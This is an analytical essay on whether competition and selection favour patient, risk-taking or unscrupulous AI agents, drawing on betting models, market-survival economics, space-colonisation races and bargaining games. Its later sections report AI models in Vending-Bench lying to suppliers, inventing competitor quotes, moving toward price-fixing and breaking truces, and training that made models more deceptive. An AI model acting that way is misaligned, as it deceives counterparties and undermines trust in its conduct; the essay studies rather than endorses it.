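| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 50% | 10% | −3.3% |
| 100% | 20% | ruin |

The two columns differ because a percentage gain does not make up for an equal percentage loss. An agent that stakes half its wealth each time, wins once and loses once ends with 1.5 × 0.5, or 75 per cent, of what it started with.

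The agent that stakes everything does best on average but almost always ends up with nothing. The probability that it survives 20 rounds is 0.6 to the power of 20, or about 0.00004. If it survives, it is about a million times richer, which brings the average over all cases to 38 times its starting wealth. The agent that stakes 20 per cent typically has about one and a half times its starting wealth after 20 rounds, and it never goes broke.

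An agent's values affect which of these stakes it prefers. If twice as much wealth is always twice as good, as it might be for an AI that counts paper clips or happy lives, the agent will stake everything in every round. If each doubling is worth the same as the last, which economists call logarithmic utility, it will stake 20 per cent. An agent that mostly wants to avoid poverty will stake less. For example, one that tries to make 1 divided by its wealth as small as possible will stake about 10 per cent, and after 1,000 rounds the 20 per cent player will typically have roughly 150 times as much wealth.

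This is an exception to strategy-stealing. The agent that stakes everything could easily copy the 20 per cent player, and it may understand that it would last longer if it did. But it would do worse by its own standards, because its expected wealth after 20 rounds would be 2.2 times what it started with instead of 38 times.

The cautious agent can also lose to a less rational version of itself. A version that wrongly believed the bet won 69 per cent of the time would stake 20 per cent and grow as fast as possible. Blume and Easley found the same thing in markets, where rational traders can lose everything to traders whose rules are irrational. *A Numerical Study on the Evolution of Portfolio Rules* recounts a related result, that investors with logarithmic utility drive out those who follow the capital asset pricing model, a standard textbook rule for choosing investments, if both groups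 invest at the same rate.

If total wealth is limited and there is enough time to reach the limit, even an agent that cares only about the average should play carefully. Suppose that nobody can hold more than 1,024 times their starting wealth, and that there is time for 2,000 rounds. An agent that stakes everything each round has to win ten in a row to reach the limit, and has a 0.6 per cent chance of doing so. An agent that stakes 20 per cent is almost certain to reach it, typically after about 340 rounds. The matter within reach is also finite, so patient agents with different attitudes to risk may choose similar strategies. But this requires enough time, which they would not have if a rival might claim everything first.

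### When copies share the same luck

So far, each agent has faced one bet at a time. An AI with many copies running can face many bets at once, which can reverse the result.

Let each copy stake all it has on its own bet, with luck that is independent of the others'. A copy that loses disappears, and a copy that wins can afford to make one more copy of itself. The population then grows by an average of 20 per cent a round. If q is the probability that a lineage descended from a single copy eventually dies out, then:

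q = 0.4 + 0.6 × q²

A lineage that starts with one copy dies out if that copy loses its first bet, or if it wins and both of the resulting lineages die out. The probability of this is q = 2/3. A lineage that starts with ten copies therefore has a 1.7 per cent chance of dying out, and one that starts with a hundred has practically none. A large population of copies that each stake 20 per cent on independent bets grows by only 4 per cent a round. Staking everything ruins a single agent, but it is the fastest policy available to such a population.

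But if all the copies bet on the same coin, they are like a single agent again, and staking everything destroys them all. Real AI systems will face a mixture of separate and shared risks. A warehouse fire affects only the copies in one place, but an attack that exploits a software flaw may work on every copy that has it.

*Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015) shows that shared luck can hurt careful agents too. In its model, every rational investor picks the portfolio with the best chance of avoiding a catastrophic loss. Because they all pick the same one, a rare downturn can ruin them all at once, and over time this becomes almost certain to happen. A few investors with unusual, individually worse portfolios survive. A lineage of AI systems that wants to last would therefore benefit from having its copies do different things in different places, and the copies could still all have the same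 goals.

### Where attitudes to risk stop mattering

*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) describes economies in which attitudes to risk don't affect who survives. In these economies, total wealth stays within fixed bounds and markets are complete, meaning traders can buy or sell a claim on every possible event. Survival then depends only on a trader's beliefs and its discount factor, the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one.

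The reason is that traders sell what they care least about. Each gives up wealth in futures that it considers unlikely, or too distant to matter, in exchange for wealth in futures that it considers likely or near. In the long run, whoever put the most weight on what actually happened holds nearly everything. If the periods are independent of one another, a simple index ranks the traders:

survival index = ln(discount factor) − Σ p × ln(p / q)

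Here p is the true probability of each outcome and q is the probability the trader gives it. The second term is zero if the trader's beliefs are right and grows as those beliefs become less accurate. In the 60 per cent bet, a trader who knows the true odds and has a discount factor of 0.96 scores −0.041. A trader who thinks the chance is 70 per cent but has a discount factor of 0.99 scores −0.033. The second trader ends up with the wealth, despite having less accurate beliefs, because they are more patient.

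This is good support for Christiano's claim about patience, but these conditions are unlikely to hold for expanding AI systems, whose economy would be growing. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) finds that attitudes to risk matter again in a growing economy. Other things being equal, the less risk-averse trader survives. A more risk-averse trader also dislikes uneven consumption, so when it expects to be richer later, it consumes more now and saves less.

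Markets would also be incomplete, since nobody can buy insurance against every kind of theft, war or software flaw. Blume and Easley explain that in incomplete markets, over-optimistic traders can push asset prices so high that well-informed traders sensibly decide to spend more now. The well-informed traders then save too little to stay in the market. In a later paper on asset prices, Blume and Easley add that the earlier conditions for survival are necessary but not sufficient. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) presents a model in which the survival of less rational traders depends on how the different types of trader affect one another's returns and on the difference in their costs.

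One result in the 2007 survey applies to AI systems that earn money for people. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner studied firms that try to pay their owners as much as possible over time. Such a firm keeps its reserves below some ceiling and pays out the rest, so a long enough run of losses eventually bankrupts it. The firms most likely to survive keep more for themselves. An AI that hands its profits to its owners would face the same risk, while an AI with only distant goals would not have to make such payments.

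Among agents that are equally patient and take the same risks, selection doesn't favor one purpose for wealth over another. But an AI that wants the people alive today to live well can't save as much as the most patient agent without failing those people. Even if its makers aligned it perfectly, it will fall behind more patient savers unless some of its resources are set aside for the long run.

### Patient fanatics

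Selection for patience is reassuring only if patient agents tend to want good things. In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) doubts that they do. Religious fanatics, Nazis and Maoists have all cared strongly about the distant future, and a world shaped by any of them would be terrible by Christiano's standards.

Crawford models the contest with the replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory:

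dx/dt = x × (f − f̄)

Here x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the average rate across the population. The equation is closely linked to the market models, since the economist Norman shows that traders' shares of consumption can follow it when the traders have logarithmic utility.

If the only groups are patient altruists and people who care about the short term, and the altruists always spread faster, they eventually make up almost the whole population. Crawford then adds fanatics. The altruists start at 1 per cent of the population with a spreading rate of 1.5, the fanatics start at 0.2 per cent with a rate of 1.8, and everyone else has a rate of 1. In the equation, the altruists' share rises to just over 20 per cent, then falls back to about 1 per cent by the twentieth time step, when fanatics make up nearly all the rest.

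Crawford chose the rates in this example himself, and he admits that a fanatical group is unlikely to spread faster than altruists all the time. In another of his runs, ten fanatical groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2, and spread at only 0.8 the rest of the time. The altruists spread at a steady 1.5 and come out ahead, although some fanatical group is always growing faster than they are. As with the bets, the average over the whole run matters more than the result of any single round.

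The fanatics seriously weaken Christiano's case for optimism, but they don't undermine his account of selection. If selection favors patience regardless of its purpose, patient fanatics should do as well as patient altruists, and the balance between them will depend on how many of each there are at the start. This makes early AI alignment more important, and it also makes it important whose aims the AI systems serve.

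Crawford also questions whether patient altruists would gain influence over people with short-term aims. Altruists worry more about causing a catastrophe and about being wrong about what is good, so they are more hesitant to do anything drastic. People with short-term aims can change the distant future without meaning to. His example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

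The example shows that short-term aims can have long-term effects, but not that the aims themselves last. A politician who alters the climate for centuries does not give people in those centuries a reason to share his aims. A better objection is that doubt about what is good can make people hesitate. It need not slow them down while they are only gathering resources, because flexible influence is useful whatever they decide later. But it does slow them down when the fastest way to gather resources might also destroy everything, and a fanatic who does not mind that risk would then move first.

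## Would a race through space burn the resources it is run for?

An agent that copies its fastest rival can keep its share of the resources, but that share is worth little if the two of them use up most of the resources in the race. This is called burning the commons, after the title of Hanson's 1998 paper on space colonisation. How much a race would burn depends mainly on how much extra speed uses and how often the colonists have to stop.

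### Seeds and oases

Hanson pictures space as nearly empty, with scattered "oases", such as stars, that hold most of the useful resources. Self-replicating probes, which he calls seeds, land at oases and grow into colonies. Each colony spends what it has built on launching new seeds farther out. Nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases, so the first seed to land at one claims it. Hanson thinks such rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.

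Each colony has to decide how long to grow before launching, how far to send its seeds, and how fast and sturdy to make them. A longer wait allows more seeds, but it costs time. A longer flight means fewer stops, but dust, cosmic rays and breakdowns destroy more seeds on the way. At the frontier, competition settles these choices. The colonists found there are the ones whose strategy solves this problem:

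maximise x / T, subject to G ≥ 1, where G = R / (C × A)

Here x is the distance between stops and T is the time from one landing to the next, so x / T is the average speed, including stops. G is the average number of seeds from each colony that survive the flight. It depends on the resources R the colony has gathered by launch, the resources C used for each seed, and the number A of seeds that must set out for one to arrive. The condition G ≥ 1 means that each colony must at least replace itself.

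Suppose that only one seed in 1,000 survives a flight of 100 light-years, that seeds fly at half the speed of light, and that a colony can launch 1,000 seeds after 50 years, a number that doubles every five years. A colony that launches at 50 years has one surviving seed, and its line advances 100 light-years every 250 years. A neighbour that waits ten years longer launches 4,000 seeds, and four survive. But after 40 stops its descendants are 400 years late, and other colonists already hold the oases they were aiming for. A third colony launches 500 seeds after 45 years. Its line moves fastest, but it halves at every stop and soon dies out.

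Hanson's first result is that G is exactly 1 at a stable frontier. If colonies there averaged more than one surviving seed, some could launch slightly earlier or aim slightly farther, still replace themselves, and pull ahead. Their descendants would then be the frontier. This continues until colonies have no surplus left to trade for speed, and the growth at each oasis only makes up for the losses between oases. In the example, 999 of every 1,000 seeds are lost, along with almost everything the colony built.

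Sturdier seeds are a great advantage in such a race. If seeds face the same risk in every light-year, halving that risk reduces the number that must set out for one to arrive, on average, to its square root. Where a trillion ordinary seeds would be needed, a million with half the risk would do, or a thousand with a quarter of the risk. A colony would therefore put a lot of resources into shielding, which is another way for the race to absorb them.

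The result requires colonists whose values differ or can change, colonies free enough to act on those differences, and enough distance between the starting points of separate waves for selection to have time to work. Hanson's 2008 chapter states the requirements slightly differently, as enough stability of "personalities" from one generation to the next, enough generations, and enough variation. These are close to Lewontin's conditions for selection in general. Hanson thinks the variation need not be widespread at first, because one or two colonists determined to win at any cost would be enough, given enough generations. He gave at least a 5 per cent chance that these assumptions together would apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years, but he does not claim that this is likely.

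### Behind the frontier

Most of the colonised volume would eventually lie far behind the frontier, so the behaviour of the colonists there matters more for the final use of resources. In the 1998 model, they descend from frontier colonists and keep their ancestors' preferences, so they want to catch up but cannot. Each generation is more numerous than the last but falls farther behind. They have no interest in projects with slow returns, and they will not settle at an oasis where growth is below a certain rate.

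Hanson added in 2008 that behaviour behind the frontier would depend on how fierce the race had been. After a moderate race, the stragglers would be a mix of unlucky colonists with fast strategies and others with slightly slower ones. After a fierce race, they would be gamblers, since a colonist far behind would give up a medium speed for some chance of a very high one, even at the risk of going much slower. Some groups might also cooperate along a whole path of colonisation, keeping outsiders away and making sure no two of their seeds aimed for the same oasis. Groups that did this well would slowly take over more of the frontier.

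The race would leave more behind than the phrase "burning the commons" suggests. Hanson compares it to a wildfire that turns "most easy kindling into a residue of charcoal and ash" but hardly touches the slow-burning trunks. The kindling stands for whatever supports fast growth, and the trunks for resources that take too long to extract, which may include most of a star's mass and light. Hanson was partly trying to explain why a region that aliens had already colonised might still look untouched. Astronomers had surveyed 230 nearby Sun-like stars and found that surrounding matter intercepts less than 1 per cent of each one's light, so he meant the model to be consistent with enormous quantities of unused resources.

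Hanson allows for a slower second wave of colonists with different preferences, who live on resources that grow too slowly to interest the first. If they start from the same place and travel at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, they reach about half of its volume, provided that the first wave has not run into a rival from elsewhere. He says slower waves are perhaps the most serious omission from his analysis. This matters for values that slow colonists down, because those who lose the race for the frontier could still keep some of what lies behind it. The settlers who stay put in his 2008 chapter would be in a similar position, with the best resources gone and the slow-growing ones mostly intact.

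Neither of Hanson's papers estimates what fraction of all resources the race would consume, and critics have pointed out that both are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth. The Sun turns about seven parts in a hundred trillion of its mass into light each year. If every star in the galaxy were like the Sun and colonists used all their light for 10 million years, they would use less than a millionth of the stars' mass. Anyone who thinks a race would waste most of the resources has to show that colonists could burn stars much faster than they burn naturally, and that the colonists would gain by it.

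### What speed costs

Sandberg worked out the price of speed for a civilisation that can convert matter entirely into energy. Suppose that it makes a fraction f of its launch mass into probes and uses the rest as fuel. Accelerating a mass M to speed v takes (γ − 1)Mc² of energy, where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), a number that is 1 at rest and grows without limit as v approaches c. If the total launch mass is R, the probes have a mass of fR and the fuel supplies (1 − f)Rc². Setting the energy needed equal to the energy available gives γ = 1/f, and therefore:

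v = c × √(1 − f²)

| Fraction made into probes (f) | Fuel per kilogram of probe | Speed | Delay behind light over a million light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 kg | 0.44c | 1.3 million years |
| 0.5 | 1 kg | 0.87c | 155,000 years |
| 0.1 | 9 kg | 0.995c | 5,000 years |
| 0.01 | 99 kg | 0.99995c | 50 years |
| 0.001 | 999 kg | 0.9999995c | 6 months |

Going from f = 0.5 to f = 0.1 takes nine times as much fuel per kilogram of probe and raises the speed by 15 per cent. A further elevenfold increase in fuel raises it by only 0.5 per cent. These diminishing returns are the main reason to think a race would not burn very much.

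But the last column partly supports the other side. The elevenfold increase in fuel adds only half a per cent to the speed, but it cuts the delay by a factor of 100, which matters if whoever arrives first takes everything. Two rivals with enough fuel would then each have a reason to keep adding more, despite the diminishing returns in speed, and only a physical limit on how fast a probe can usefully go could stop them.

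One of several such limits is that the probe must slow down when it arrives. With an ideal engine that emits only light, a probe braking from 0.87c must start with 3.7 kilograms of total mass for every kilogram it delivers, and one braking from 0.995c must start with 20. At the exhaust speed Sandberg gives for a fusion rocket, these numbers rise to about 64,000 and more than 80 billion. A probe might avoid needing most of this fuel by braking with a magnetic sail, or by coasting until the expansion of the universe slows it down.

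Heat also limits a probe's speed, because at these speeds the thin gas between the stars hits it like a beam of radiation. Sandberg calculates that a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at a γ of about 12, which corresponds to making 8 per cent of the launch mass into probes. A rod-shaped probe with a front of one square centimetre could reach a γ of 96, which corresponds to about 1 per cent of the launch mass. Probes made of ordinary matter would therefore have no use for the fuel in the last row of the table unless they could deflect the gas. Sandberg notes that stronger structures would remove some of these constraints, if anyone can make them.

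Because f describes only the mass set aside for launching, the fuel also has to be compared with the resources the expansion can claim. At a γ of 3.7 (about 0.96c), the mass of one solar system would be enough to send at least 5,000 tonnes of probes to each of the roughly 10²² stars in the reachable universe. Even a γ of 100 million, far beyond what a probe of ordinary matter is likely to survive, would take at most about 100 million solar systems, or one part in a hundred trillion of the stars within reach. Sandberg concludes that fuelling the expansion uses a very small part of what it can claim.

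He makes two exceptions, and both concern the number of probes instead of their speed. The first is a dangerous route, where the number of probes needed for one to arrive grows exponentially with distance. A civilisation that insists on going farther than is safe could therefore use up almost any amount of resources. The second arises when both sides travel at the speed limit and the outcome still depends on chance. A side can then improve its odds only by launching more probes, and there is no obvious point at which to stop.

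### Many short jumps or a few long ones

Hanson and Sandberg also disagree about how often colonists would stop. In his 2008 chapter, Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably and rapidly travel a million light-years in one voyage, so the fastest way to go far is to stop frequently and rebuild. In earlier work with the mathematician Stuart Armstrong, Sandberg described one solar system sending probes directly to every reachable galaxy, which then send probes to every star around them.

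Selection needs many generations to turn a small advantage into a large one. Suppose one type of colonist leaves 0.1 per cent more surviving colonies per stop than another. If colonists cross 100,000 light-years in steps of 10 light-years, they go through 10,000 generations, and the first type's numbers grow about 22,000 times as much as the second's. If they cross in two jumps, the first type's numbers grow only 0.2 per cent more. Two jumps also leave little opportunity for unusual values to appear, and the launching civilisation chooses the values of most of the colonists.

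Within a galaxy, two jumps may well be enough. Between galaxies there is more reason to stop, because a coasting probe loses speed relative to its surroundings as the universe expands. Sandberg reports that a probe launched once at half the speed of light can get about 4 billion light-years away. If it stops every billion years to regain its speed, it can get about 7.5 billion light-years away, and if it could regain its speed continuously, about 7.7 billion. Very rare stops therefore provide nearly all the benefit. With one stop every billion years, 100 billion years of travel would include only 100 generations, and the 0.1 per cent advantage would add up to about 10 per cent.

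Racers might stop more often than this if it helped them get ahead. For example, harvesting the nearest stars first can give them the energy for a faster long-range launch. But this adds only a few generations at the start, rather than thousands along the way.

It would be more worrying if probes could gather material and multiply in flight. A single probe that lands in the middle of a galaxy 100,000 light-years across needs at least 50,000 years to spread to the edge. A rival fleet that left 10,000 years later, grew on the way and arrived spread out over the whole galaxy would find most of the stars unclaimed. A society could then live, do research and compete aboard the fleet for the whole voyage, and the fastest groups would reach new material first. Selection would have as many generations as it has in Hanson's model, and much of the matter along the route would end up as exhaust.

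A fleet that refuels on the way has to accelerate whatever it picks up to its own speed, which takes more energy the faster it is moving. Refuelling may also require detours. Raising the speed from 0.99c to 0.999c takes more than three times the energy and shortens a journey by less than 1 per cent, so making the path 1 per cent longer to pass near useful stars cancels the gain. Frequent refuelling therefore looks unattractive close to the speed of light, but the case for it is much better at 0.1c or 0.2c.

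### A contest for one galaxy

Researchers who study risks from AI have recently debated this without reaching agreement. The more optimistic side holds that a small fraction of a civilisation's resources can send an enormous number of probes at almost the maximum speed, so burning more would bring no further gain. The other side answered at first that the energy needed rises without limit as a probe approaches the speed of light. This is true, but it does not show that anyone would want to use that much energy for the last fraction of speed, and the optimists replied that adding another 9 to 0.999c gives no meaningful advantage.

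The pessimists' better argument is that a side can send more ships instead of faster ones, including warships as escorts. They added that colonists in the middle of the colonised region might never run out of targets. This could happen if direct flights became uncompetitive beyond about ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies, and if colonists could convert a star to energy quickly, perhaps by feeding it to small black holes. The colonists of each newly settled galaxy would then have other galaxies within range and the means to fight for them.

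They also offered a simple game to show why this could be wasteful. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each spends some amount c of what it owns, and takes a share of the second galaxy in proportion to its spending. Player A's final holding is:

U = (0.5 − c_A) + c_A / (c_A + c_B)

The first term is what A has left of the first galaxy, and the second is what it wins of the second galaxy. A should keep burning resources until burning a little more would win it only as much as it burns, which happens when c_B / (c_A + c_B)² = 1. If both players reason this way, they burn the same amount, c, and the condition gives c = 0.25. Each player burns half of what it started with, wins half of the second galaxy, and ends up with 0.75. If they had split the second galaxy without a contest, each would have had 1.

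The waste grows with the number of players. If ten players each own a tenth of the first galaxy, the same reasoning leads each to spend 0.09 of a galaxy, so together they burn nine tenths of a galaxy competing for one.

These losses come from assuming that a player's share always depends on its spending relative to its rival's, however much both have already spent. Sandberg's lottery tickets fit that assumption, but a race with a firm limit on useful spending does not. If a thousandth of a galaxy were enough to build every probe that could make a difference, each player would burn that much and stop.

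The waste also depends on how much the players compete for at once. If the prize were a billion galaxies, each player would willingly burn its entire half of the first galaxy, and together they would use up about a billionth of the total. So Sandberg can be right that expansion uses a small share of the resources, even if the players burn all they have at the start. But if they win the same billion galaxies one at a time and burn everything they hold at each step, they will have only one galaxy between them at the end. Long jumps keep both the waste and the selection small because they require few stops, but many short jumps could make both large.

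One researcher used to think that Hanson was probably right, but after some work on the question over a year, he lowered his credence that an uncoordinated race would waste most of the galaxy's resources to about 30 per cent. His reasons were that extra speed brings diminishing returns, that a star's long-term energy is difficult to use up quickly, and that one or two jumps are likely enough to settle a galaxy. He was less sure about a race to send the most spacecraft, and thought that nobody yet had a strong argument either way. His assessment seems about right, since the physics makes a ruinous race for speed unlikely but does much less to rule out one in numbers of spacecraft.

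### A rival that does not mind the waste

In the original game, both players dislike waste. Each would rather have 1 than 0.75, so both would sign an agreement to split the second galaxy if they could rely on it. If they fail to agree, they lose a quarter of everything, which matters a great deal for how much good the resources do. But each side still gets half of what remains, so the contest hardly affects which values last.

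Fear of attack could also waste resources if it makes patient owners use them before the universe has cooled. Sandberg cites an estimate that this could reduce what the owners get from their resources by a factor of 10³⁰, whatever they value. He also warns that they may be unable to enforce ground rules once they have spread out of one another's reach.

The game as first proposed has no player that cares only about gaining new territory, but we can replace one of the patient players with such a "locust." The locust has no other use for its half of the first galaxy, so it spends all of it. The patient player's best reply is to spend about 0.21 of a galaxy, which wins it 29 per cent of the second galaxy and leaves the locust with 71 per cent. The patient player ends up with 0.59 of a galaxy, compared with 0.75 against another patient player.

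The patient player could have copied the locust and burned its whole 0.5. The two would then have split the second galaxy evenly, but the patient player would have ended up with 0.5 instead of 0.59. Strategy-stealing can keep the shares equal here, but a player that values what it burns does better by accepting a smaller share.

How much the locust gains depends on how much there is still to win:

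| Size of the prize, in galaxies | Patient player spends | Locust's share of the prize | Patient player ends with | Locust ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 71% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 50% | 5 | 5 |

If the prize is at least twice the players' combined resources, the patient player also burns everything, and the locust has no advantage. As the prize gets smaller, the patient player holds more back, and it does not compete at all once the prize is no larger than what the locust burns to get it. A locust would therefore gain on patient rivals mainly near the end of an expansion, when what remains to be claimed is small compared with what they already hold. This fits the Eudaimonians' plan to race first and stop later. The result assumes that the locust cannot take what the patient player kept, and that both started with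 equal resources.

Even a locust might agree to avoid the contest. It gets 71 per cent of the second galaxy by fighting, so it would gain territory if the patient player offered it 72 per cent without a fight. Neither would burn any resources, and the patient player would have 0.78 of a galaxy instead of 0.59. But the patient player would still get only 28 per cent of the second galaxy, when a rival with values like its own would have settled for half. The locust can demand more because it is willing to burn everything.

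A second game from the same debate illustrates this point without locusts. At most one of two players, A and B, can win. A gets 3 if it wins and 2 if B wins, because A thinks B's victory would be nearly as good as its own. B gets 3 if it wins and nothing if A does. Both get nothing if both lose. A moves first and can press a button, surrender or pass. Pressing the button gives A a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance that both lose. If A passes, B has the same three options, but the button now gives B the 60 per cent chance of winning. If B also passes, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

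B would press the button if it got the turn, since a 60 per cent chance of winning is better than a 50 per cent one. A can predict this, so it expects passing to be worth 1.2 on average. If A pressed the button, it would get 1.8 on average. Surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. Nobody takes a risk and nothing is wasted, but B always wins. As with the threats Christiano discusses, A can't copy B's strategy, because A has more to lose.

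The optimists reply that real contests between patient groups are rarely like this. If alignment works well, such groups mostly want resources for the distant future, and one group's gain is the other's loss. Threatening to destroy everything is then no more natural for one side than for the other. The optimists also expect values as extreme as the locust's to be uncommon among those who negotiate, which would make agreement easier. The pessimists answer that an agreement can be easy to reach and still favor one side. Both players in the button game would accept its outcome without haggling, even though it is bad for the one that cares what happens if it loses.

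## Which values carry a cost that cannot be put off?

The locust in the contest for a galaxy and player B in the button game both gain an advantage by not minding a loss that their rival minds. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith devoted much of a July 2025 talk to advantages like this. He accepts that agents with good values can often keep up by copying their rivals' strategies. But some values concern what happens during the competition, so their holders cannot set them aside until it is over.

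### The cost of alignment and the cost of the values

Schaeffer (2025) records in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* that Carlsmith distinguishes two "alignment taxes". The first comes from getting an AI to hold the intended values at all, since an aligned AI may take longer to build or cost more to run. The second comes from the content of those values, such as a rule against certain acts.

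A company might want an AI that improves its users' lives, while its rival wants one that gets as many clicks as possible. Clicks are much easier to measure than improvements in people's lives, so the rival can train its AI sooner and more cheaply. Better alignment methods would shrink this advantage. But even if engineers could give any AI any values for free, the company's AI would still get fewer clicks than the rival's because it would refuse to keep users up all night.

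Aligning an AI is harder when its goal is hard to specify and check, which can be true of bad goals too. A tyrant who wants his subjects to love him sincerely would have much the same trouble as the company. Training can add to the problem, as the AI safety researcher Mallen explains in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. If an AI can score higher by disobeying its instructions, training selects against the wish to obey them, and he expects this to get harder to avoid as companies train AIs on more difficult tasks. Christiano adds that even if alignment methods existed, some people might not use them, and might instead hand their resources to an AI with other aims because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

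Carlsmith thinks the cost of the values themselves is the clearest explanation for why many people would still be uneasy about competition between AIs if alignment were solved. The harm such a cost does depends on its size, whether its holder can postpone it, and how it recurs. If two types start level and one gives up 1 per cent of its resources at every doubling, that type has only 15 per cent of the total after 170 doublings. A recurring cost does much less harm if it stays the same size while its holder grows. A type that gives up a tenth of its starting resources at every doubling ends up with 44 per cent, because after the first few doublings that amount is a tiny share of what it has.

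### What locusts do not mind losing

Carlsmith imagines a locust and a paper clip maker both arriving in a new galaxy, where they could burn nearly everything to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. The locust would have no reason to hesitate, but the paper clip maker would hate to lose so much material. It cannot put off that loss, because the galaxy itself is what it would burn, and it faces the same choice in every galaxy it reaches.

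It should still burn some of what it owns while much more remains to be won, as in the contest for a second galaxy. Locust values are therefore a serious objection to the claim that most values can grow equally fast, but the objection is strongest late in the race, and it holds only if burning more resources wins more territory.

The cost could also become permanent if settled places are hard to defend. One commenter on the talk gave about an 80 per cent chance that defence has the advantage in space, and estimated that ignoring locusts altogether would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. He thought that whoever arrives first could defend a place with few resources, but conceded that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they cannot dodge. Carlsmith is rightly surprised by how confident people are about space warfare, since nobody has observed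 it.

Carlsmith has since become uncomfortable with the word "locust" because he thinks it makes an enemy of someone before anyone has met them. In ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition*, a podcast interview, he uses it more loosely for any agent that wants things like power or military strength for their own sake, in a way that puts others in a worse bargaining position. Agents can be locusts in this sense to different degrees. A state that somewhat enjoys having a large army is slightly more willing than its neighbours to pay for one, which gives it a slight advantage over them in an arms race.

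### Refusing to lie, steal or cause suffering

An AI cannot put off obeying a rule against lying. If it lies now and plans to be honest once it has won, it has already broken the rule, whereas a Eudaimonian can delay making people happy without violating its values. Obeying the rule also puts the AI at a disadvantage repeatedly, because each new deal is another chance to lie.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that a simulated audience would prefer. They instructed the models to stay truthful. The training made the models more persuasive, but in 18 of 20 comparisons it also increased some kind of harmful content, such as false claims about a product.

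After training, one of the models, Llama, won about 56 per cent of its sales contests against its untrained version, up from half. El and Zou also showed the pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's at almost the same rate, in 520 of 925 cases. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent.

That is only about one extra false pitch in 300. Even if each had turned an even chance of winning into a certain win, they would explain less than 0.2 of the 6 percentage points gained. Nearly all the improvement must have come from pitches that passed the check for honesty, although the check was done by a language model, which may have missed subtler exaggerations. In the elections, populist rhetoric could explain more of the gain. The other model, Qwen, used it in 30 per cent of its statements after one training method, up from 26.7 per cent. By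 the same calculation, that increase could account for up to 1.7 of the 2.4 points Qwen gained. On social media, Qwen's rate of disinformation almost tripled under the other method, but Llama's fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent and Llama still won more readers.

El and Zou's results suggest that a model writing advertisements would lose little by being honest. They did not measure this directly, because they did not train a model to win while penalising it for lying.

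This cost may be larger for AIs that run a business. The testing company Andon Labs runs Vending-Bench, a test in which models manage a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models but performed worse. The model usually turned down unethical schemes to avoid punishment, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had talked about integrity. The company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a return to rougher methods. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price, and was the only one of three competing models to propose fixing prices.

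In a later test, Claude Opus 5 also invented quotes from competitors. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model recognised that price-fixing could break American competition law, but later moved towards price-fixing anyway. It broke 11 truces, while the GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one. Vending Times's *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 also finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

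These results are only weak evidence that scruples reduce earnings. The models differ in skill as well as honesty, and nobody has shown how much of the money came from cheating. The competitors also wrote to one another under pseudonyms, and a year may be too short for a bad reputation to cost them much money.

How long a value slows growth matters as much as the size of the slowdown. If lying let rivals grow 3 per cent faster through all 170 doublings, an honest type that started at the same size would end up with about 3 per cent of the total. If lying helped only for the first ten doublings, while there were still many people to fool, the honest type would end up with 45 per cent. Similarly, a rule against seizing other people's property is no disadvantage where attackers would lose more than they gain.

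Some strategies might be competitive because they make others suffer. Carlsmith's example is a political system that runs most efficiently by exploiting its workers. He points out that the common reply, that free societies have done better than tyrannies, rests on only a century or two of evidence from a small sample of the possible systems.

Whether an agent can keep pace with exploiters depends on whether it forbids suffering or weighs it against other things. Suppose an exploitative strategy creates one miserable worker for every thousand people who will later live well, and each miserable life cancels out ten good ones. The misery then reduces the final value by 1 per cent. Someone who cares only about total welfare would copy the strategy if it increased their final resources by much more than 1 per cent, and so would keep pace, while someone who refuses on principle would fall behind.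 Weighing suffering therefore keeps concern for welfare competitive, but it requires a serious moral compromise, and an AI that reasoned this way could do terrible things because of an arithmetic mistake.

It is also unclear how often causing suffering would help anyone expand faster. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* lists ways that space settlement could multiply suffering even under human control, such as people spreading wild animals to other planets. This is a serious moral worry, but refusing to do it wouldn't slow anyone's expansion, because the animals don't contribute to it.

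### Protecting people and checking successors

Good values may require an AI to protect living humans, who are fragile and cannot be backed up. Carlsmith counts this as a special vulnerability, because a rival that needs no humans has nothing comparable to protect. The AI cannot put off protecting humans until the race is over, because there might be none left by then.

The resources needed to keep humans safe need not grow with the AI's total resources. Once an AI has the whole solar system to work with, it could leave the Earth alone and give up very little, since less than a billionth of the Sun's light falls on it. The danger comes earlier, while most of the competition takes place on Earth. If a rival that ignores human safety grows 10 per cent faster for the first 20 doublings, enough for about a millionfold increase, and has no advantage after that, the careful side still ends up with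 only a fifth of the total. A rival could also threaten humans directly, and the resources needed to protect them would then depend on how much the rival put into attacking them.

Keeping people comfortable takes more resources than keeping them alive if their idea of comfort rises with their wealth, because the amount needed then never becomes negligible. The AI could promise them a much better life later, but a later reward is no substitute if the AI values their comfort in the near term.

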